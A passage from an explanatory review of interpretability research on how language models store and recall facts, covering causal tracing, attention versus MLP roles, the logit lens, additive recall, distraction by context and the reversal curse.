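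In all four models, the early effect was strongest in MLP layers at the last subject token, so the pattern doesn't require a model to read in one direction. Reading in one direction may still sharpen the pattern. Among facts to which LLaDA and Llama gave similar probabilities, LLaDA's peak effect was only 18 to 57 percent of Llama's. LLaDA is a better test than Dream, which started from Qwen's weights and could have inherited the pattern. When Park and Jo edited the models, the layers that worked best partly overlapped with those that tracing had identified.

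### Early attention in Qwen

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen models may be an exception to the MLP pattern. They tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 prompts that the models answered correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in some of them this effect was larger than the effect of restoring MLP outputs.

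The DeepSeek models in the study were Qwen or Llama models with further training, and their results mostly matched those of the models they were built on. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large, so the results didn't divide perfectly by family. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP sizes, numbers of heads, attention designs and vocabularies, but none of these explained the difference.

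A second experiment seemed to contradict the first. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector but held either the attention or the MLP outputs at their noisy values, in the layers where that component's effects were most concentrated. They call this severing. The table shows how much of the restoration effect this removed.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
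| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | About 0% | 84% |

Judging by these numbers, Qwen depends on its MLP layers as heavily as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing a layer underestimates the role of attention, because information can take another route around it. They therefore ran a third test, zeroing the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token over five consecutive layers and measuring what share of the model's 50 most likely tokens were similar in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early attention substantially reduced this share in most Qwen models, and they concluded that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

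Another explanation is that removing early attention leaves the MLP layers with only part of a name. Most names have several tokens, and an MLP layer at "Merkel" has no information about "Angela" until attention brings it there. Without the full name, the MLP layers may fail to identify the person, even if they hold all the facts about her.

This would also reconcile the first two experiments. In a noisy run, restoring the attention output supplies the name to the MLP layers again, and they can use it to recall the fact. In the severing experiment, the restored vector may already contain the full name, so recall would still depend on the MLP layers but little on attention.

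Choe and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the restoration experiment with 100 single-token subjects. Early attention was still more important in the Qwen models than in the GPT models, so assembling names can't fully explain the difference. But this doesn't show that attention stores the facts, because a token can also attend to itself, and the attention output then contains a re-encoded copy of the token's own vector. Restoring that output in a noisy run could give the MLP layers the subject's identity without adding any fact about the subject.

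Later results mostly support the view that early attention prepares the subject for the MLP layers. Park and Jo found that the MLP layers had the main effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, and early attention a secondary one. However, they restored ten layers at a time, which favours a component whose effect is spread over many layers. Choe and colleagues found that the attention effect in Qwen was concentrated in very few layers, so the ranking may depend partly on how many layers are restored at once.

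*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests how attention and MLP layers work together in LLaDA. Restoring attention in the first layer and the MLP outputs in the next eight recovered an effect of 0.943, about as much as restoring everything in the early layers (0.936). Restoring either part alone recovered less, and attention outputs alone recovered at most 0.389, even when restored in every layer. We would expect this if the MLP layers recall facts using something that attention first writes at the subject. LLaDA isn't a Qwen model, so the result doesn't settle the question for Qwen.

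A more direct test would use single-token subjects in a Qwen model and restore only the early attention outputs, while holding every MLP output at the subject token to its noisy value. If the model still recovered the right answer, those MLP layers couldn't be supplying the fact, and the case that attention stores it would be much stronger.

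## How does a model produce a fact when asked for it?

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must pick out the owner from everything else it has learned about Beats Music. It also processes the name several tokens before the end of the prompt, where it has to give the answer. Knowing which layers matter doesn't explain how it does this. In the best-known account, attention looks up the answer in the subject's vector. Later work suggests that the model more often adds up partial clues, many of which depend on only the subject or only the relation.

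### Three steps to "Apple"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied 1,209 CounterFact prompts with GPT-2 XL and 1,199 with GPT-J, all of which the models completed correctly. (Geva had also led the earlier study of what activates MLP neurons.) They propose that recall takes three steps:

1. At the last token of "Beats Music", early MLP layers add many properties of the subject to the residual stream.
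2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position read the subject's vector and write "Apple".

The first step is consistent with what causal tracing had suggested. Geva and colleagues developed attention knockout to find out when information reaches the last position. The method extends the causal mask to chosen earlier positions. Blocking "Beats Music" in chosen layers stops the last position from attending to those tokens there, and softmax divides its weight among the remaining tokens. If "Apple" then becomes less likely, the prediction depended on information carried by the blocked connection.

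They blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer may move in the next. Preventing the last position from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, for example from 0.5 to 0.2. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the subject does. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually stayed the same if the last position could still read the last subject token, but typically lost 50 to 100 percent of its probability if the last position could read only an earlier subject token.

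Part of the 60 percent drop is unrelated to the subject. Many prompts begin with the subject's name, and blocking the first position harms the prediction whatever token is there, perhaps because attention heads use it as an attention sink. When Geva and colleagues left the first position readable, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the prediction's probability by up to 40 percent, and information about the relation still reached the last position before information about the subject.

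### What the subject's vector contains

Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at the subject by the output matrix, as if the network ended at that layer, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens to see what information the model had added there. Researchers call this method the logit lens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

They then measured what share of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. The average of the subject tokens' starting vectors gave only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J, so most of these tokens must come from later processing.

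Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token cut the share by about 88 percent in GPT-2 XL, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30 percent. Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in Qwen models. The GPT-2 XL results are good evidence that MLP layers produce the associations, but an association may not be a fact. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

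### Extracting one attribute

The subject's vector contains many associations, but only one answers the prompt. To find where the model extracts it, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to what each attention and MLP layer added at the last position. They counted an extraction whenever the top token for a layer matched the model's final prediction.

| Share of prompts with at least one extraction | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
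|---|---|---|
| By an attention layer | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| By an MLP layer | 31.3% | 41.0% |

The two rows overlap, since both kinds of layer can extract the answer to the same prompt. Attention extracts it more often, but not for every prompt. When the last position could not attend to the subject, attention still extracted the answer in about 30 percent of prompts in GPT-2 XL, possibly because the relation tokens had already picked up information about the subject.

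The heads do more than pass on whatever is strongest in the subject's vector. In GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens in that vector, but first in the attention output. A few very low-ranked answers could account for much of that average. Extraction also depended on the earlier MLP processing. When the researchers gave later attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 percent.

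In some cases the head's own weights link the subject to the answer. Geva and colleagues combined each head's output part, W_OW_V, with the token vectors to find which output tokens each input token promotes most. In 30.2 percent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, a head had the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, one head links "iPod" to "Apple". Seven heads in GPT-2 XL each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and these heads encode hundreds of such pairs, including "Korean" and "Seoul".

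This confirms that attention weights in real models can hold associations as well as select positions, as the theory of fact storage allowed. But some of these associations are guesses based on a name. One head links the "van" in Philippus van Limborch to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam", and another links "Sven" to "Swedish". The "van" link would give the wrong nationality for Ludwig van Beethoven, who was German. Because the 30.2 and 39.3 percent figures include such guesses, they don't measure the share of facts about individual subjects that attention heads store.

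### Reading vectors as words

Attention knockout measures changes in the model's actual prediction, but most of the other results depend on the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the lens assumes an intermediate vector is already in the format the output layer uses, and that its readings are correlational. This assumption can fail badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer and gave interpretable predictions from earlier layers too.

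The assumption is safest for what a layer adds at the last position, because the model multiplies the sum of those additions by the output matrix at the end. Later layers may cancel some of them, but the extraction rates still have a fairly direct meaning. The model never applies the output matrix to the subject's vector in the middle of the network, however. If "Apple" ranks 1,000th there, it may be only faintly present, or it may be strongly present in a form that the right attention head can read and the output matrix can't. In the second case, the jump from 1,000th to first could happen because the head translates "Apple" into a form the output matrix can read, rather than because it selects "Apple".

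The share of subject-related words may likewise rise only because the vectors become easier to read in later layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is approximate, especially in early layers. They argue that a change of format is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the share keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

The lens also shows only what a single token can express. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) notes that it misses concepts that take several tokens and directions that don't line up with the vocabulary. In the extraction test, the predicted token may be only the start of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

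A vector can have a strong and specific effect even when it looks meaningless through the lens. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built vectors for tasks such as naming a country's capital by taking the difference between a model's activations with and without worked examples. Some of these vectors made models give the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, yet their top tokens were incoherent. They worked best when added in layers 2 to 8, while right answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32. Failing to find a word in a vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector lacks the information, though this result for tasks doesn't show that facts are equally hard to read.

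### What a question can select

If the three-step account is right, recall looks like retrieval from a temporary store. In "Beats Music is owned by", the MLP layers fill the store at "Music", and attention at the end of the prompt reads from it. The causal mask guarantees that the stored content exists before the query, and knockout shows that the answer depends on reading it.

The condition that a cue selects the content is harder to meet. What a head at the last position takes from the subject is

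a × W_OW_V x

where x is the subject's vector and a is the attention weight, a single number. The relation can change a, but it can't change anything else in the product. Suppose the matrices turn the vector for Beats Music into an output that adds 5 to the score of "Apple" and 2 to that of "music". With an attention weight of 0.8, the head adds 4 and 1.6. If a different question lowers the weight to 0.1, it adds 0.5 and 0.2. The head still promotes "Apple" two and a half times as strongly as "music", whatever the question.

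The query therefore selects a position, and the head's fixed matrices determine which attribute comes out. The model needs different heads to answer different questions about the same subject, and the relation must determine which heads read the subject. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that this can work, using one head for each relation. Each head reads the subject if the prompt contains its relation, and otherwise reads the relation token. The paper also gives a construction in which attention spreads its weight evenly and an MLP layer does the selecting, so the theory doesn't show which method trained models use.

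When a head's own weights supply the association, the subject's vector is the cue and W_OW_V is the memory, much like the outer-product memories described earlier. The query and key only direct attention to the position that holds the cue. This can still count as retrieval, but the head doesn't find the fact at that position.

Through attention, later tokens probably read the subject at several stages of its processing, rather than only from its finished vector. Hochman and colleagues took the subject's vector from the layer after which the model needed no further processing of the subject. They gave this vector to all later layers and gave the earlier layers vectors for a different subject. Llama 3.1 8B then failed to produce the right answer in 44.5 percent of cases, and Qwen3 8B in 56 percent. The other subject may have interfered, but Llama still failed in 37 percent of cases when every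 layer received the finished vector. Information that later tokens need from an early stage may no longer be available in the same form at the end.

Attention can read information from the subject successfully and still deliver a false answer. Geva and colleagues included only correct predictions, but *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared correct and incorrect ones in Llama-3-8B. When a wrong answer depended on the subject, attention carried as much information from the subject to the last position as when the answer was right. It carried less when the wrong answer didn't depend on the subject, though this is partly because the paper sorted the errors by that dependence. The first result suggests that the same process passes on true and false associations.

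### Adding up partial evidence

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) tested more directly whether the question selects the attribute. The researchers used 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model from EleutherAI. Apart from a rescaling step, a model's final scores are a linear function of the residual stream, so they could calculate how much each head added to each token's score. They also split each head's contribution by the position in the prompt it came from.

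They called a head a subject head if the part of its contribution that came from the subject was at least ten times the part that came from the relation, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They called the rest mixed heads. The table shows what each type does in the Colosseum example and its average share of the correct answer's score across all prompts. It leaves out several components that lowered the score.

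| Component | Mainly reads | Promotes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Colosseum" | Italy, Rome and other associations | 18% |
| Relation heads | "country" | Many countries | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | Italy above other countries | 27% |
| MLP layers at the last position | That position only | Many countries | 30% |

Most of these components couldn't answer the question alone. "Italy" ranks first because it is the only candidate that all of them promote. The same process shows in the next-highest candidates the researchers checked, which were "Albania", a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and "Rome", which is closely tied to the Colosseum but isn't a country. A clean lookup of the Colosseum's country wouldn't explain why "Rome" ranked so high.

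Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed penalty subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although no single part of the system checks for divisibility by 6. The method closely resembles how attention heads store facts in the theory of Nichani and colleagues, where the answer is the word that appears on both the subject's list and the relation's list.

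Subject heads often promote an attribute regardless of the question. One promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is which country he is from. Chughtai and colleagues looked for heads that attend more to the subject when the relation calls for the attribute those heads supply, which is how a query would select a fact. They found only a handful, all involving countries. In this model, then, selection happens mostly in the sum of the heads' outputs and little in the match between queries and keys.

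The importance of each component varies widely between relations. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution to the scores raised the model's error on "plays the sport of" by 17 percent, while removing the MLP layers' direct contribution raised it by 483 percent. On "plays in the league called the", the increases were 170 and 105 percent. The shares in the table are averages, so they don't hold for every relation.

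The choice of prompts may also favour the additive account. Most of the answers were sports, countries, cities and other members of short lists, which a relation head can promote all at once. A head seems less able to usefully promote every possible answer to "The author of this book is". The larger Pythia-6.9b also behaved differently. One of its relation heads favours basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it reads only the relation tokens. The difference disappeared when the researchers prevented those tokens from reading the subject, so the answer must already have moved from the name to the relation tokens. Larger models may combine the subject and relation earlier, which would make the final step more like reading a stored answer.

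### Signs of the relation in single heads

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) examines how clearly attention heads signal the relation in natural text. The researchers gave three Llama models and one Qwen model a sentence with the names removed and asked them to fill in the blanks. They recorded what each head added to the residual stream just before the model produced the second name, then trained a probe, a simple separate classifier, to identify the relation from these outputs.

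With five possible relations and five training examples of each, the probe identified the correct relation up to 91 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Using only what the heads took from the last token of the subject, it was correct about 65 percent of the time. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other tokens, as we would expect if some heads read the subject and others read the relation. The probe may have beaten guessing with the subject token alone because heads read the subject differently depending on the relation. But the subject itself also narrows the options, since if it is a star, the relation is far more likely to be its constellation than its child.

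The probe identified some relations much more reliably than others. With 16 relations to choose from in Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, was 99 percent for "constellation" and 40 percent for "part of". It was more precise for relations with fewer possible answers, and for those where fewer heads supplied most of the evidence. That would make sense if relation heads promote lists of candidates, because a short list leaves a more distinctive signal. But a probe shows only that information is available, and Popovič and Färber stress that their scores explain the probe's decisions, not the model's. A model might still answer a "part of" question easily from signals that a linear probe can't separate.

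### Changing the answer with irrelevant context

If an answer is a sum of contributions from many tokens, irrelevant words should be able to change it. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, showed this in GPT-2. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If the prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago", it answers "Chicago", although the added sentence is true and doesn't change the question.

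They repeated this on CounterFact with GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B. Before each prompt they added a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam", up to five times. The more times they repeated it, the more often the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. True sentences that denied the false answer had a similar effect. A version of Gemma trained to follow instructions could handle "not" to some extent, but they could mislead it too.

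Copying is an alternative explanation. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, an induction head could match the second "in" to the first and copy the word that followed it, "Chicago". The model would then be retrieving the wrong word from the prompt, and its recall of the fact would be unaffected. Jiang and colleagues reply that words related to the false answer also mislead the model, such as "France" when the false answer is "French". Copying single tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the model could still be copying meanings, as Feucht and colleagues found that some heads do.

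Jiang and colleagues prefer to think of the model as an associative memory that takes the whole prompt as its cue. They illustrate this with a one-layer transformer that has to name a hidden token, given a set of tokens that resemble it. In their construction, attention gives every token equal weight and averages their vectors. The value matrix then does the recalling:

W_V = Σ e_y (Σ e_x)ᵀ

Here e_y is the vector for a possible answer y, and the inner sum covers the tokens x that most resemble y. This is an outer-product memory in which many clues lead to one answer. Replacing the learned matrix in trained models with this one hardly changed accuracy. Models trained instead with a value matrix that left vectors unchanged were less accurate on short prompts. Adding clues that point to a different answer shifts the average and can make the memory return that answer.

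In the basic version of this model, attention gathers the cue without doing any matching, and the value matrix does the retrieval. In another version, where only some of the tokens were informative, trained models learned to attend mostly to those. However, the task ignores word order, so the model can't distinguish "Paris is not Chicago" from "Chicago is not Paris". The model shows how distraction could arise from an associative memory, but we can't use it to measure how much of the effect in GPT-2 comes from copying.

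*From Architecture to Output* (2026) planted false facts in 31-line prompts and compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models, which have no attention and were trained on the same data. Every transformer with at least 410 million weights repeated the false fact at least 94.6 percent of the time, while the Mamba models did so 29 to 76 percent of the time. Transformers repeated it almost as often when they had answered correctly without the planted text. This suggests that information that attention retrieves from the prompt can easily outweigh what the model recalls from its weights. The comparison doesn't show that Mamba's recall is more robust, because its fixed-size state may have lost the planted sentence by the end of the prompt.

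## What is the reversal curse?

Nearly all the experiments described so far gave a model the subject of a fact and asked for the attribute. A database can look up a fact in either direction. A search for companies owned by Apple finds Beats Music as easily as a search for the owner of Beats Music finds Apple. Language models often can't do this with facts stored in their weights. Meng and colleagues had seen a hint of this problem when their edits changed a fact in one direction but not the other.

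Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) define the reversal curse as a failure to generalise, in which training a model on "A is B" doesn't make it more likely to answer with A when asked about B. Their paper, *The Reversal Curse*, named the failure and tested it in three experiments. A direct question follows the order in which the model learned a fact, and a reverse question follows the opposite order. A model that saw the fact in both orders during training may well answer both questions, so a right answer to a reverse question isn't evidence against the curse unless we know what the training text contained.

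### Invented celebrities

For their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent people, each with a name and a description meant to fit only that person, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, by continuing its training on a small set of new texts about these people. The name always came before the description for 30 of the people and always after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, then gave exactly the right answer to new prompts.

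| Order in training | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The 50 percent is lower than the 96.7 partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The 0.1 percent is also weaker evidence than the 0.0, because a roughly correct description would count as wrong. For names, the model's 0.0 percent is worse than the 3.3 percent it would get by picking at random from the right list of 30.

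A score of zero could still hide some learning, because the right name might have gone from extremely unlikely to merely unlikely. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data, using four sizes of GPT-3 and three training runs for each. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference. In 11 of them the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one, so the results don't even hint at a small benefit that a larger test might have confirmed. (All the runs used the same 30 people, so we shouldn't conclude that training made the right name less likely either.)

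GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights and the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama-1 all failed reverse questions, with every training setting the researchers tried. They failed even though the training data also included 30 people whose facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, from which the models could have learned that such sentences can be reversed. In a larger test, with 100 people per group and 100 wordings per fact, a small GPT-3 model gave the right name 99.9 percent of the time if the name had come last in training and never if it had come first. Prompt tuning, which leaves the weights fixed and trains a few extra input vectors, didn't help either, though the researchers tried it with only one invented person. Yet GPT-3 could reverse the same statements almost perfectly when they were in the prompt.

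The result surprised many of the AI researchers the team showed it to before publication. Nanda found it unsurprising because he thinks of a learned fact as a one-way lookup. The next section examines explanations of this kind.

### Does "A is B" imply "B is A"?

Some sentences of the form "A is B", such as "The apple is red", can't be reversed, and some readers objected that a model therefore has no good reason to reverse sentences of this form. In an online discussion of the paper, Berglund, Tong and colleagues replied that even an uncertain inference should make A a little more likely when B comes up, and they had found no increase. The descriptions in their experiment were also meant to pick out a single person, which makes those sentences safer to reverse than "The apple is red".

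Their experiment with instructions avoids the objection because its two wordings mean the same thing. They trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 made-up question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". Some models learned instructions that put the question first, of the form "Answer this question with this answer", and others learned instructions that put the answer first, of the form "Answer with this when you see this question". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so that the models could learn to carry out the instructions.

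The researchers then asked the remaining 100 questions. Models that had learned the question first gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 7 percent for models that had learned the answer first. Those few successes were probably guesses, since a model can do better than chance by picking a learned answer that suits the question.

### Real celebrities

In the best-known example of the curse, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when asked. The example comes from a test in which Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each of these parents, and it named the celebrity 33 percent of the time. They counted a success if any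 of ten tries was right. The paper also gives a figure of 28 percent, apparently the average over single tries.

The 33 percent covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already given in the other direction, so the failures don't simply reflect parents it had never learned about. But these figures describe GPT-4 as it was in 2023, and a later section looks at how current models handle reverse questions.

Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative, because they didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained. They suspect the data had fewer sentences in which the parent's name came first. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. Withholding can't fully explain the gap, since Llama-1 models without any such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

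The two questions also differ in difficulty. "Tom Cruise" points to one very famous person, whereas his mother's name is obscure and could belong to several people. The researchers later agreed that Cruise was a poor example, because different texts refer to his mother by different names. The test shows a large gap between the two directions in a widely used model, but we can't tell how much of the gap came from the order of names in the training text.

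### Models trained from scratch

The experiment with invented celebrities does control the order of every fact, but it adds only a few dozen facts to a model that has already finished its main training. A model might learn facts differently during fine-tuning than it does earlier.

Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem in a 2023 study. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and each biography began with the person's name. They also trained the models on reverse questions about half of these people, such as who was born on a certain date in a certain city. The models therefore had plenty of practice with this form of question before they were tested on the other half.

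Accuracy on the other half was close to zero, even when the question listed all six of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name, which a random guess would get right one time in 400. More varied biographies didn't help, nor did mixing the questions into the main training, raising the number of people to as many as 5 million, or using larger models with GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs. The models trained on varied biographies had learned the facts, since they answered more than 96 percent of direct questions correctly. Models could answer reverse questions only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name.

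One failed variant repeated the person's full name at the start of every sentence, so a birth date in the first sentence came before the name in the second. Accuracy on reverse questions remained near zero, although Berglund and colleagues had said in the online discussion that the curse wouldn't apply to text that contains both orders. The variant probably failed because the model could copy the name from the first sentence and never had to work it out from the date. If so, an attribute has to come before the first mention of the name for the model to learn the reverse direction.

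Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't do this kind of search, whatever their size. That goes beyond their controlled experiments, which only used models with fewer than a billion weights. For larger models, they relied on tests of GPT-4 in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9 percent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 percent of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, because they couldn't check what GPT-4 had seen in training. GPT-4 did better with the Bible, where it could replace the reverse question with two direct ones by recalling a verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number.

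### Which training texts matter?

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found the same pattern with a different method, influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a given text. They studied models with up to 52 billion weights, trained in the ordinary way on large amounts of text. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the texts that most influenced the answer "George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name.

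To test this more carefully, they wrote sentences about an invented person, Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Sentences that mentioned the office first strongly raised the estimated probability of his name after a prompt about the office, even when the researchers reworded them. Sentences that mentioned the name first had much less influence. Deleting the office from those sentences didn't change their influence, so it must have come from making the name itself more likely, not from linking the name to the office.

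The effect also appeared in translation. When a model translated from English into Mandarin, texts with the English first had far more influence than the same texts with the Mandarin first. Grosse and colleagues describe the drop as at least tenfold, but in the example they print, the score fell only about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text without any English scored 0.020, so it could account for about two-thirds of the remaining influence. The other third may have come from the pairing of the two languages.

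This evidence comes from much larger models than Allen-Zhu and Li's, and from more typical training than fine-tuning on invented celebrities. But Grosse and colleagues didn't train any model on the reversed sentences. Their method estimates the effect of a small change to a finished model, and they warn that it could miss learning that requires many weights to change together. The estimates also include only the MLP weights, so they don't show whether attention weights, which can hold facts too, learn anything about the reverse direction.

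### Do people have the same problem?

Most people find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, and readers of the paper suggested that human memory might be one-directional too. Berglund and colleagues accept that people are worse at recalling sequences in reverse, but they know of no case in which people are as bad at reversing what they learned as GPT-3 was. In the discussion, they guessed that people do learn in one direction but then rehearse a fact in both orders, as a language student might repeat "casa, house, casa, house". People may also recall a passage forwards and rearrange it in their heads.

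But people seem to be good at reversing a single pair, which is a different task from reciting the alphabet or a novel backwards. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) taught 31 people and two macaques to associate pictures with sounds, always presenting each pair in the same order. They then scanned the subjects' brains while presenting right and wrong pairs in both orders. In people, wrong pairs produced a stronger response than right ones in both the learned and the reversed order, with no detectable difference between the orders. In the macaques, this happened only in the learned order.

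van Kerkoerle and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 20 baboons learned pairs of shapes with more than 80 percent accuracy. When the order changed, their accuracy fell to 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the baboons relearned the pairs slightly better if the reversed pairs matched the original ones. They must have kept some trace of the association in the other direction, which is more than Berglund and colleagues could find in GPT-3.

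Experiments with people can easily teach both directions by accident, for instance by showing both items at once. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) cites a review that found such flaws in nearly all of 37 earlier studies. In the paper's own experiments, participants saw a picture and had to choose which of two others went with it. The right answers were arbitrary, and in some trials reversing an earlier pair led to the wrong one. For example, picture 2 might be the right choice after picture 1, but after picture 2 the choices were pictures 1 and 3, and picture 3 was right. People made more mistakes in these trials than in others, even when a one-second gap separated the first picture from the choices. They were reversing the pairs even though this lowered their scores. Pigeons in an earlier study by Navarro and Wasserman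 showed no such tendency.

Adults may still rehearse pairs in both orders without being told to. Infants are less likely to rehearse deliberately, and van Kerkoerle and colleagues report that babies of four to five months also showed surprise responses in both directions. But all these experiments used pictures, shapes and sounds, and participants had many chances to learn each pair, so we can't infer how well an adult who reads once that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film could later name its director.

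## Why does learning a fact in one direction not teach the other?

Explanations of the reversal curse differ over whether it comes from the transformer's design, from how gradient descent trains it, or from how models represent names. They predict that different remedies will work, so we can partly test them by trying those remedies.

### Separate weights for each direction

The simplest explanation is that the two directions use different weights. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, made this argument when Berglund and colleagues published their results in 2023. To connect Tom Cruise with his mother, a model has to recognise "Tom Cruise" in the input and make "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more likely as output. In Nanda's sketch, an early attention head copies "Tom" to the position of "Cruise", where an MLP neuron responds to the combination. That neuron's output weights then make "Mary" more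 likely and pass on the rest of the name for later tokens.

Answering the reverse question requires a neuron whose input weights respond to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and whose output weights promote "Tom". Training the model to produce "Mary" after "Tom Cruise" strengthens the neuron for that direction but doesn't train the one for the reverse. Nanda agreed that training on reversed text should work, but thought this would sidestep the problem. He couldn't see a reasonable way for a transformer to implement the symmetry itself.

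The outer-product memory has the same limitation. Suppose a matrix stores "A is B" as

W = u_B e_Aᵀ

where e_A is A's input vector and u_B is B's output vector. Reading with e_A returns u_B. Reading with e_B returns u_B multiplied by e_Aᵀe_B, which is close to zero if A and B have unrelated input vectors. The transpose of W would turn u_B back into e_A, but a transformer doesn't multiply by the transpose. Even if it did, a question about B would supply e_B, not u_B.

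Researchers have tested this by editing a fact in one direction and asking about it in the other. In *But is it really in Rome?*, Thibodeau (2022) used ROME to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, mostly in GPT-2. The edited models generated text as if the tower were in Rome, but only when the prompt named the tower. Prompts that started from Rome produced text about the Colosseum instead, and prompts that started from Paris produced text that still placed the tower in Paris. Thibodeau also changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. A prompt that identified her only by one of her films still produced the answer "French", so the edit evidently worked only through her name.

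Xu, Ma and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023). In one example, they edit the model to continue "Paris is the capital of" with "England", then test the reverse direction by asking for the capital of England. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the new answer, in percent.

| Method | Edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
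|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| AlphaEdit, a newer editing method | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| New fact and examples in the prompt | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

Xu and colleagues ran the reverse test only on cases where the model already knew the true answer, here London. The edit leaves that knowledge in place, so the new answer has to compete with the old one, which makes the test harder than it looks. But this competition can't fully explain the failures, since most methods didn't make the new answer more likely. The yes-or-no results also fit a one-way lookup. The question "Is Paris the capital of England?" contains "Paris", so the model can start from the entry that the edit changed.

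ROME is designed to write a one-way entry, so its failure in reverse is weak evidence about how ordinary training stores facts. The fine-tuning result is better evidence, because gradient descent could have found a two-way solution but didn't. Even when a model learns both directions, the two may stay separate. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs of this in models whose training had removed the reversal curse (see the next section).

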